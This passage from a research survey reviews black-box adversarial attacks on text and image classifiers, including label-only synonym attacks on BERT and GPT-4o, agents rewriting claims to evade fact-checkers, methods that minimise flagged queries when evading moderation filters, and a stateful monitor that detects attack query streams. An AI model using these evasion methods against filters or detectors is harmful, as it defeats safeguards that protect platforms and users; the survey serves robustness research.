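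| Yahoo, question topics | 79.1% to 8.0%; 4.5% | 73.7% to 4.2%; 6.3% | 71.1% to 2.4%; 6.1% |

The attack reduced the accuracy of three networks, BERT, InferSent and ESIM, to between 4.0% and 5.9% on SNLI and MultiNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. It changed 12.6% to 18.2% of the words.

In most of these tests, the attack reduced accuracy further than TextFooler and changed fewer words, even though TextFooler uses the classifier's scores. But unlike TextFooler, the label-only attack does not require a minimum similarity to the original text, and it keeps querying to improve a text that already fools the classifier. Its altered SNLI sentences had an average similarity of only 0.45.

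Maheshwary and colleagues also measured what each stage contributes. These are the share of words changed and the similarity when the target is BERT:

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| random start only | 20.1%, 0.60 | 24.3%, 0.57 | 34.6%, 0.22 |
| random start and restoring | 6.0%, 0.80 | 9.7%, 0.74 | 21.0%, 0.26 |
| random start and genetic search | 4.2%, 0.81 | 7.2%, 0.74 | 18.0%, 0.37 |
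| all three | 3.1%, 0.89 | 6.7%, 0.80 | 16.7%, 0.45 |

Restoring words alone achieves most of the reduction. Without this step, the genetic search does slightly better but takes at least five times as long.

The altered IMDB reviews rarely transferred. Those made against BERT lowered WordCNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 85.0%. The attack reverses as much of its change as it can while BERT still misclassifies the review, and Szegedy and colleagues had found with images that the smallest successful changes seldom fool other networks. The altered SNLI sentences transferred better, and those made against BERT lowered ESIM's accuracy from 86.0% to 53.0%.

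### The same design as the image attacks

The three stages follow the plan of the Boundary Attack, which also starts from a misclassified input and moves toward the original. Both attacks query the target only to check the label, because the attacker can measure the distance from the original without it. TextDecepter works in the other direction, starting from the original text, as score-based attacks do.

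The search is coarser in text than in images, because a word is either restored or not, while an image attacker can use binary search to stop almost exactly on the boundary. A starting point is also harder to find. Almost any noise image gets a wrong label, but the text attack can replace words only with synonyms, so it can fail before the search begins. Its success rate depends entirely on the random start, because the later stages only improve texts that already get a wrong label.

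### How many queries it needs

Maheshwary and colleagues do not report query counts, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the maximum. One search for a better synonym can take 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms. The attack may run this search 25 times for each changed word, so changing five words could take about 6,400 queries, plus those for checking combined texts.

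Three later papers tested the attack on BERT with fixed limits: Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*. The last two columns show the share of words changed:

| Test | Query limit | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | none stated | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
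| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,000 for IMDB, 150 for MR | 18.8% | 24.1% |

The attack leaves more words changed when it is allowed fewer queries. But the last two tests' results on IMDB differ by a factor of more than three with the same query limit. The tests used different BERT classifiers, and the 2026 test counted the queries for the random start toward the limit, which may explain part of the gap.

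The number of synonyms also matters. Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word and counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words. It then succeeded against BERT on 55% to 82% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with roughly 90% or more in the original tests.

With very few queries, the success rate can be misleading because it doesn't measure how much of the text an attack changed. In the 2026 test, the label-only attack's random start fooled BERT on 90.7% of MR reviews within 50 queries, while TextFooler fooled it on only 13.7%, even though TextFooler uses the model's scores. The random start flips labels quickly because it replaces many words without first checking which ones matter. After 50 queries, the label-only attack had changed 31% of the words in its successful texts, compared with 11% for TextFooler.

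### Which attack came first

The attack by Zhao and colleagues appeared in 2017 and needed only labels. Saxena was therefore wrong to write that no earlier work had attacked text classifiers using only labels, and Maheshwary and colleagues were wrong to describe themselves as the first to explore the setting for language. Maheshwary's group cites the 2017 attack as an earlier decision-based attack. TextDecepter appeared in August 2020, four months before their paper. In between, *Learning to Attack* (2020) presented an attack that learns from experience and can also run on labels alone.

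Later papers still often credit Maheshwary's group with the first label-only attack on text. Liu and colleagues do so, while Yu and colleagues also list TextDecepter. The group's December paper influenced later designs more than TextDecepter did, and several of them start as it does, by randomly replacing words with synonyms.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers group attacks. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) says that earlier black-box attacks that rewrite whole sentences were mainly label-only or "blind" (ignoring the classifier's answers). Attacks that replace individual words normally used scores until 2020.

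### Learning more from each label

Most later label-only attacks are designed to find an adversarial text similar to the original with fewer queries. TextHoaxer (2022) and LeapAttack (2023) treat word replacements as movements in word-embedding space and estimate a gradient there, much as label-only image attacks do with pixels.

TextHacker, the attack by Yu and colleagues, uses labels instead of scores to rank words by importance. It changes words in a misclassified text because those changes often correct the label, whereas most changes to a correctly classified text leave the label as it was. The attack keeps a weight for each word position. It lowers the weight if the label stays wrong after a change, since that position probably matters little, and raises it if the label becomes correct. Against BERT on IMDB, this reduced the share of words changed from 6.2% to 3.4%. In a test on Amazon's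 sentiment service with only 20 reviews, TextHacker succeeded on 15 (75%) and the 2020 attack on 13 (65%).

*LimeAttack* (2023) estimates word importance from the original text. It deletes different sets of words, records the predicted labels and fits a linear model with one weight per word. Like TextDecepter, it assumes that contributions are additive, but for words instead of sentences.

Liu and colleagues improved the restoring stage. Their attack recalculates the similarities after every restored word, whereas the 2020 attack decides the order of restoration once. It then looks for better synonyms by sampling a few instead of testing them all. With 1,000 queries, it changed 3.6% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 5.6% for the 2020 attack. Most of the benefit again came from restoring words. Against WordCNN, the random start changed 31.0% of the words. Restoring and random replacement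 reduced this to 3.9%, and choosing synonyms more carefully reduced it further to 3.3%.

Many earlier attacks do not change a word again after restoring it, even if a different combination would have been better, but LBA can. It also estimates which candidates are promising before querying them, based on their similarity and fluency and on the positions that have flipped labels so far. With 50 queries on MR, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 31.0% for the 2020 attack and 21.6% for TextHoaxer. Guo and colleagues also used it against large language models acting as classifiers. With at most 50 queries per review, it fooled a version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR reviews, changing 19.8% of the words.

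*PivotAttack* (2026) returns to the earlier approach of starting from the correctly classified text. It uses labels to look for a set of words that keeps the label stable even when the other words change, and then replaces the words in that set.

### Crafting a text without querying the target

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) crafts adversarial text without querying the target classifier. Its "hard black-box" setting is easy to confuse with "hard-label", but it means that the attacker does not see even the labels while crafting the text. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on other data for the same task. A language model then keeps the first half of the original text and writes a new second half, guided by the substitute's gradient toward a wrong label. The attacker submits the finished text to the target once.

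The attack fooled BERT on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two collections for detecting sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam collections. TextFooler and other score-based attacks had success rates near zero on all four, but Na and colleagues allowed them only ten queries per text, too few to rank the words of most messages. Replacing half of a text is also a much larger change than replacing a few words. The attacker still has to know what task the target performs.

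*SEP-Attack* (2026) also relies on transfer. It uses several substitute models to create a set of candidate texts by replacing words with synonyms. The attack counts as a success if any candidate fools the target, so the attacker may need more than one attempt.

Other researchers still query the target but rewrite whole passages instead of replacing individual words. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to rewrite claims to evade automated fact-checkers. With at most ten queries per claim and only true-or-false answers, the agents succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against modern systems and 97% against an older one. Word- and character-level attacks crafted on substitute models succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against the modern systems. A defence based on patterns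 in the successful rewrites reduced the agents' success rate by up to 65%.

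## Human judgments of the altered texts

An attack on a text classifier counts as a success when the label changes, but if the meaning has changed too, the new label may be correct. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new label. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to ask people, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is put.

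### The attackers' own checks

Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers 100 altered film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also compared altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers call a small difference, although it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

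Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge 100 altered texts from each of two collections. Maheshwary and colleagues had a quarter of their altered texts judged in a similar way, but do not say how many people took part. In both studies, raters gave similarity in meaning a score of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Attack and texts | Same label as original | Similarity | Grammar, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
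| TextFooler, MR film reviews | 92% | 0.91 | 4.01 (originals 4.22) |
| TextFooler, SNLI sentence pairs | 85% | 0.86 | 4.27 (originals 4.50) |
| Label-only attack, IMDB film reviews | 96% | 0.93 | 4.44 |
| Label-only attack, SNLI sentence pairs | 92% | 0.90 | 4.13 |

Even the published examples include doubtful successes. In one sentence pair from Maheshwary and colleagues, the first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the second sentence, and BERT no longer classified it as implied by the first. BERT's new answer was correct, because the first sentence doesn't mention skating. Jin and colleagues concede that replacing "kid" with "girl" can also change the correct answer. They also found wrong word senses, such as "testify" for "shows", and broken grammar, as in "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

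Most human evaluations of text attacks used few raters. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the evaluations for 15 attacks. Eight used between two and six raters, three used none, and two had no reported number. The other two were the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, with 20 raters, and TextBugger, with 297.

### Two synonym attacks under stricter limits

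*Elephant in the Room* (2020), an independent evaluation, found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and the genetic attack using workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each attack on each dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had proposed.

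The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural word, which the checker flagged 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals. Workers asked to guess whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time. They labeled 57% of TextFooler's reviews as altered, but also 19% of the real ones.

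To set the limits for the stricter version of TextFooler described earlier, Morris and colleagues looked for the similarities at which workers agreed, on average, that the meaning was unchanged. They chose 0.9 for words, up from 0.5, and 0.98 for sentences, alongside the grammar check. These are the results against BERT:

| Texts | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
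|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5%, 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1%, 14.8% |

Workers also found the stricter attack's reviews harder to spot, and were right 58.8% of the time. In one review, the original TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and the stricter version changed it to "some clever traits". Both changes fooled BERT. The word-similarity limit caused most of the fall in success. Without that limit, the stricter attack succeeded on 52.9% of MR reviews, compared with 28.7% without the sentence limit and 11.6% without the grammar check.

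### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked workers about single replacements instead of whole texts. They took 100 word pairs from each of four attacks on BERT and another 100 per attack with a few surrounding words. Workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the replacement preserved the meaning:

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Share above 5 ("somewhat agree"), in context |
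|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Adding context lowered PWWS's ratings the most because its thesaurus often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it requires higher sentence-encoder similarity than TextFooler or BERT-Attack, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

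Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it is valid. They estimate the share of valid attacks as Σ p(i)·qⁱ, where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of replacements that are valid. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. They conclude that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid.

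The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, if anything, because several acceptable changes together may still alter the meaning. But the assumption could also make the estimate far too low. If a quarter of texts contained only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The requirement is also strict, since a review with one odd word may still be clearly positive.

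They also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning can drift a little at each step. Comparing with the original reduced its success rate from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates were only 8% and 11%.

One defence was to train BERT on randomly reworded texts and combine its answers for eight rewordings of each input. This cut TextFooler's success rate to about 4%. However, the rewording step was applied only to finished adversarial texts, so an attacker who could query the whole system might do better.

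### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks on sentiment classifiers, using reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, without seeing the other version. They correctly labeled 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. The often-quoted 28% error rate on adversarial texts therefore includes mistakes people would have made anyway, and the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of it.

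Readers gave the correct label to 55% of the texts altered by BAE and by CLARE, two attacks that use a language model. This is little better than guessing. They correctly labeled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

Participants thought that 60.3% of the altered texts were computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When told how many words had changed, they found 52% of the changed words. They rated the clarity of the altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. When they later saw altered texts beside the originals, they rated how well the meaning had been preserved at 2.11 out of 4.

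The sample had roughly equal numbers of texts at each level of change, up to 40% of the words changed, which is not the mix an attack normally produces. Texts with more changes seemed more suspicious and further from the original meaning, so the average ratings for suspicion and meaning depend on the mix. The share of correct labels did not vary with the amount of change.

### Ratings of newer attacks, 2025 and 2026

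Guo and colleagues compared their label-only attack, LBA, with four others, including the 2020 attack by Maheshwary's group. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 altered reviews for each attack and collection. For the 2020 attack, they chose the original label 62.8% of the time on MR and 64.4% on IMDB, far below the 96% that Maheshwary and colleagues had reported for IMDB. Much of this gap probably comes from the limit of 700 queries per IMDB review, which left about 20% of the words changed. LBA did better, with 70.4% on MR and 90.6% on IMDB. The volunteers did not label the original reviews, so their error rate on unaltered text is unclear.

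*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared task on misinformation detectors that produced a much harsher result. At least two people compared each altered claim with the original, and a third joined them if they disagreed, according to CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report the ratings for their own score-based attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. The attack fooled the detectors more than 99% of the time in most automatic tests, but only 7% of the rated claims kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. This was the lowest result of any team, so it is not typical of all attacks. Fazla and colleagues blame the attack's option to delete words and its use of replacements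 from a language model, which can include antonyms.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) found no such loss. Raters judged how well deceptive statements matched a summary of the event they described. The originals averaged 3.89, and two kinds of altered statement averaged 3.83 and 3.85, differences small enough to be due to chance. But a summary leaves out most details, so this comparison could easily miss smaller changes in meaning.

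### Why the ratings disagree

Four of these studies rated TextFooler, which makes it possible to compare their designs. The last column converts each average rating to a scale from 0 to 1, which is only a rough guide because the questions differ:

| Study | What the raters saw and judged | Result | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | text alone: sentiment | 92% same label | – |
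| Dyrmishi and colleagues | text alone: sentiment | 85.9% correct | – |
| Jin and colleagues | both texts: are they similar? | 0.91 out of 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | both texts, changes highlighted: same meaning? | 3.28 out of 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | both texts: same meaning? | 2.47 out of 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | short extract, change highlighted: same meaning? | 3.47 out of 7 | 0.41 |

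The two sentiment results are fairly close, although one comes from two judges and the other from a large survey. The high label agreement and the low meaning ratings can both be right, because a reader who sees only the altered text cannot tell what has changed, and a review can lose much of its content while remaining positive.

Wording probably explains part of the gap between 0.91 and the other meaning ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. Hauser and colleagues add that workers comparing two long texts may not look closely at the few changed words. A short extract directs attention to the change but leaves out the rest of the review, which might clarify the intended meaning.

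Judgments of naturalness also depend on whether readers can see the original texts. Dyrmishi's participants noticed grammatical errors in 24% of BERT-Attack's texts when they saw them without the originals. When they saw the originals too, they said the attack had introduced errors in 55%. For CLARE, the figure was 54% without the originals and 16% with them. The two parts of the survey used different texts, so the figures are not directly comparable.

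### When awkward text is good enough

An attacker trying to get past a spam or moderation filter may not care whether the text sounds natural, as long as its readers understand it. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues also accept that the right standard depends on the attack's purpose. The participants in their study knew that a program had altered some of the texts, so ordinary readers might notice less.

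An altered text can have bad grammar or suspicious wording and still serve the attacker, but a change of meaning can defeat its purpose. Readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, yet they usually still recognized the sentiment. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful has failed, and awkward wording can give away a phishing e-mail. Most of the claims that Fazla and colleagues altered would be useless to an attacker, because they no longer conveyed the original misinformation. The ratings of reviews may also be a poor guide to spam, where changing one product name can ruin a message.

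### How much of the reported success survives

If readers only have to recognize the original sentiment, nearly all of TextFooler's successful attacks still count, because readers labeled its texts correctly 97% as often as unaltered ones. The ratio is 81% for all nine attacks in the survey together, but only 62% for BAE and CLARE. Guessing would give about 56%.

Attacks succeed much less often if people must agree that the meaning is unchanged. Under Morris and colleagues' limits, TextFooler kept between 6% and 16% of its original success, depending on the collection. The strictest limits tested by Hauser and colleagues left 9% and 12%. These figures may be too low, because fixed similarity thresholds also reject some replacements that people would accept. The genetic search recovers little of the loss. Under Morris and colleagues' limits, it succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews and needed about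 4,400 queries per review instead of 27.

For the 2020 label-only attack, volunteers rated only the sentiment of the altered texts, and only for runs with a tight query limit. Their ratings show that the attack often destroys the original sentiment when queries are scarce. It remains unknown how many of the attack's successes would still count if it could make as many queries as it needed but had to preserve the text's meaning.

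## Benchmarks and re-evaluations of the attacks

Readers can't tell which attack on images is strongest by comparing results across the original papers, because each group chose its own networks, photographs, query limits and limits on the size of the change. The limit on the size of the change can decide the result by itself. In one *BlackboxBench* test, the block search of Moon and colleagues succeeded on 27% of images when it could change each pixel value by up to 1/255, and on all of them when the limit was 32/255.

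Definitions of success differ too. In targeted attacks, some wrong classes are much easier to reach than others. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target at random, while *BlackboxBench* used the class the network ranked in the middle for each image. Label-only attacks also depend on their starting image, which may be noise or a photograph of another class, depending on the paper. Small samples add chance variation. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, 19 out of 20 tests on 50 images will give a figure between about 69% and 91%. With 1,000 images, the range is about 77.5% to 82.5%.

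Average query counts have a less obvious flaw, because most papers average only over the images that an attack fooled. Suppose two invented attacks each try ten images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| eight easy images | 200 queries each | 400 queries each |
| two hard images | 5,000 queries each | failed |
| success rate | 100% | 80% |
| average over successes | 1,160 | 400 |
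| average with each failure counted as 10,000 | 1,160 | 2,320 |

Attack B is slower than Attack A on every easy image and fails on both hard ones, but its average over successes is about a third of Attack A's. Attack A comes out ahead if the failures are counted, or if the attacks are compared only on the eight images where both succeeded.

### Twenty-nine attacks under the same conditions

To remove most of these differences, *BlackboxBench* implemented 29 query-based attacks (13 label-only and 16 score-based) and 30 transfer attacks in one framework. It ran the query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For ImageNet, it limited ℓ∞ distance to 0.03 and ℓ2 distance to 3, and allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. Most of the attacks would not have produced any targeted examples within 10,000 queries.

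Against ResNet-50, CISA was the best label-only attack for both goals and both distances. MCG was the best score-based attack, with PRGF close behind. All three combine the target's answers with information from a substitute model. Among the random searches, RayS was the best label-only attack and the Square Attack was the best score-based one. SignHunter did best among the score-based attacks that estimate gradients without a substitute. These results broadly support those originally reported for RayS, the Square Attack and SignHunter. OPT and Sign-OPT did poorly, as their perturbations were still large after many queries.

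The attacks ranked in the same order on five random sets of 1,000 images, again with one image per class. But results for individual images varied widely, and some images resisted every attack or required a very large number of queries. Plots of the regions around a few of these images suggest that they lie far from the decision boundary.

The benchmark's average and median query counts also cover only successful attempts. The researchers ran most attacks with both distances, including some designed for only one, so an attack may rank low only because it was adapted poorly.

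### Giving every attacker the same resources

Even within a common framework, a comparison is unfair if one attacker knows more than another. CISA and MCG need a substitute model, while RayS and the Square Attack do not, so the first two owe part of their lead to that extra resource. Suya and colleagues therefore sorted the 164 attacks in their survey by whether the attacker can query the target, what the answers contain, how much data the attacker holds, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. They argue that researchers should compare attacks only within the same category and give older attacks every resource that a new one uses.

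They tested this on ODS-RGF, a score-based attack that takes its search directions from substitute models. Its designers had compared it with the Square Attack, which had no substitutes. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four substitutes and used them in a very simple way. They crafted examples on the substitutes first, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed to transfer:

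| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

With one extra step, the older attack needed less than a tenth of the newer one's queries.

Query counts also leave out computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. Against Inception v3, the Bayesian attack fooled more images when few queries were allowed, but RayS fooled considerably more when the attacks were compared by running time. An attacker who pays for each query might prefer the Bayesian attack, while one who can query an encrypted copy of the model at home would probably prefer RayS. The paper that introduced the Bayesian attack did not compare it with RayS,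 although RayS had appeared at the same conference a year earlier.

Many published tests are too easy to separate good attacks from mediocre ones. The Square Attack's first query is only random noise, yet it fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images in the untargeted test. Suya and colleagues recommend targeted attacks, smaller changes and robustly trained networks as harder tests. With changes limited to 16/255, almost all the transfer attacks they ran against ordinary networks came close to 100% success, but at half that limit success rates could fall below 60%.

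### What losing the scores costs

Targeted attacks are much less effective when the scores are hidden. In the 2018 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the label-only attack needed about 230 times as many queries as the one with full scores. Suya and colleagues report that the gap is still wide with stronger attacks. Their best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks that see all the scores succeeded almost every time with the same number.

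The gap is much smaller for untargeted attacks. In their designers' separate ℓ∞ tests, which set the same limits on queries and on the size of the change, RayS needed on average about eight times as many queries as the Square Attack against ResNet-50 and about four times as many against Inception v3. These averages include only successful attacks, but this hardly distorts the comparison because both attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The ratios are approximate because the two groups may have used different images.

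### Newer architectures

Most early attacks were tested on convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet. *BlackboxBench* added a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers. For most attacks, these two were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3, from 2015, was about as hard to fool as the newer networks for several attacks, including Sign-OPT and Bandits, so age alone does not explain the difference.

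They measured difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. This treats a failed attack as if it had used only as many queries as an average success. If the two columns of the invented example were two networks under the same attack, the first would score 1,160 and the second 500. The ratio would make the second network look easier to fool, even though the attack needed more queries on its easy images and failed on the hard ones. The finding for the newer architectures is probably still right, because the researchers report that most attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often, but the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

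The proposed explanation is that the newer networks have smoother decision boundaries, while those of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 break into many small regions. An untargeted attack that starts near these regions has more wrong classes within reach. The evidence is a set of plots of a plane through three photographs, which can illustrate the idea but not establish it. The newer networks were no safer against an attacker with access to their internals. Small harmful changes therefore seem to exist for these networks too, but to be harder to find through queries.

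*BreakingBED* tested compressed networks against local search, GenAttack and several white-box attacks. Networks whose weights and activations were all +1 or −1 resisted attacks better than the full-precision originals but were less accurate on ordinary images. One small network's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.5% to about 83% after this conversion.

### Robustly trained networks

Training on adversarial examples weakens many attacks that work well against ordinary networks. *BlackboxBench* tested targeted ℓ∞ attacks on two ResNet networks trained this way, with up to 100,000 queries per image. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. QEBA and two related attacks succeeded on around 40% of images, and RayS on more than 70%. The success rate of MCG, which uses both scores and a substitute model, was only 10% to 15% lower than against an ordinary ResNet-50.

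The high figures are weaker evidence about robust training than they seem. One of the two networks was trained to resist changes of only 1/255, while the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, nearly eight times as much. In Chen and Gu's own untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, with a similar limit, a robustly trained network kept 54% accuracy, even though untargeted attacks are easier.

Robust training also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, from 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to between 43% and 63% for the benchmark's three robustly trained versions. RND, a defence that takes less computation, adds random noise to every input. It mainly increased the number of queries that attacks needed and did not greatly reduce their success, whereas robust training lowered their success without much change in the number of queries. Another defence, AAA, adjusts the classifier's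 scores to mislead the attacker. It reduced attacks' success substantially and needs no retraining, but it works only against attackers who use scores.

### When some queries cost more than others

All these comparisons count every query equally. That makes sense when the attacker pays a fixed price for each, but a filter for spam, malware or prohibited images may punish users whose submissions it blocks. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a measure that separates the two kinds of query:

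cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged.

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base price of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier labels as bad, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for each of these, such as the risk of losing an account. Flagging depends only on the classifier's answer, so a harmless picture that the filter blocks counts as flagged, while a prohibited picture that gets through does not.

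They ran label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 network and treated the original class of each photograph as the one that a filter would block. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median distance of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
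| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 |

At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. The unmodified attacks rank in the same order in both columns, but the new measure changes the ranking once the attacker modifies them to avoid flags.

Most of these attacks find the boundary by binary search. Suppose the line between an accepted image and the blocked original has 1,000 steps. Binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, about half of which are flagged. Moving one step at a time from the accepted side may take 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A compromise, with long strides first and single steps afterwards, takes about 63 queries, two of which are flagged. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle with the same structure, in which the goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a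 fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

The one-way search helps OPT most because OPT spends nearly all its queries measuring distances, which was wasteful by the old count. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump mostly test random directions near the boundary with one query each, and about half of these queries are flagged. With the one-way search, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced OPT's flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, which moved it from last place to ahead of the standard versions of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. A version of HopSkipJump that uses OPT's distance measurements needed about 610 flagged queries.

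The savings require many accepted queries, about 1.7 million for the modified OPT. By the formula, the modified OPT is cheaper than standard HopSkipJump only if a flag costs at least 6,300 times as much as a basic query. For the modified HopSkipJump, the threshold is about 3,300. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so it is unclear whether either modified attack would be cheaper.

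RayS needs far fewer extra queries to reduce its flags. The modified version caused 103 flags instead of 244 and made about 390 queries in total instead of 328, so it costs less if each flag adds at least half the price of a basic query. The researchers also tried both versions with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of sexual images, which charged the same price for every query. To reach the same median change, which was large enough to notice, standard RayS caused 172 flags and the modified version 79. They calculate that if a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need about 25 accounts for the standard attack and 12 for the modified one.

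Score-based attacks usually start from the blocked original, so nearly all their queries are flagged until they succeed. They may still cause fewer flags than label-only attacks if they need far fewer queries. A pure transfer attack causes no flags before the final attempt, but an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers also has to submit bad examples, which can be flagged.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, balance flagged and unflagged queries instead of avoiding flags almost regardless of how many unflagged queries that takes. They search for the boundary more cautiously than binary search does, and they choose random directions to favour unflagged queries. Debenedetti's group had thought it hard to get such direction tests flagged less often without already knowing the shape of the boundary.

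### Watching for similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries, even when it would accept each one by itself. Dang and colleagues had suggested this for malware detectors without testing it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a monitor for images. It works as follows:

1. Convert each query from an account into a list of 256 numbers and store it. A neural network does the conversion, and its training teaches it to give similar lists to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it.
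2. Calculate the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones.
3. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack, cancel the account and clear its stored queries.

The researchers measured the monitor's success by how many times it detected an attack before the attack found an adversarial example, because each detection would force the attacker to open a new account. They tested two targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. The label-only version of NES averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections, and the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. The monitor therefore detected both attacks about once every 51 queries, which is close to the highest rate its design allows, since it needs 50 earlier queries and starts again after each detection. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence depends on new accounts being expensive.

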